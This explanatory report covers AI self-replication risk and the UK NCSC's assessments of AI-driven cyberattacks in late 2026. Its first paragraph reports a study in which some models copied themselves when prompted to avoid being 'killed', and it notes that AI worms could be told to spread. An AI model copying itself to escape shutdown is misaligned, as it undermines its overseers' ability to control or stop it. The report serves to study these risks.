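A model that can replicate won't necessarily do so unprompted. By late 2025, AISI had no evidence of models replicating spontaneously. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Such a prompt doesn't directly ask for a copy, but it gives the model an obvious reason to make one. Whether a model replicates spontaneously matters less if someone wants to release an AI worm, because they could tell it to spread.

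### What officials saw in autumn 2026

In September, software companies were repairing faults at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. This was still the case when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual review on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC nevertheless warned that an unprecedented rise in attacks could come within months. It also expects AI malware to hit UK infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

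Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true if attackers had begun using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if reports of the new attacks took a few weeks to arrive.

The NCSC judged that AI tools worked faster than human attackers working without them, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The attacks were also easy to notice, and ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly all of them.

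This is one of the few official comparisons between AI agents and people doing the same work, and it clearly favours the agents on speed and cost. However, it gives no figures, and quieter attacks may have gone unnoticed. People used these tools to attack organisations, so the comparison isn't evidence of self-replication. It also doesn't show that communicating helped the agents.

The NCSC issued a more serious assessment on 1 December, after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted fault. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and fix faults within hours. Both measures would lower the reproduction number of any worm, whether or not it contains an AI model.
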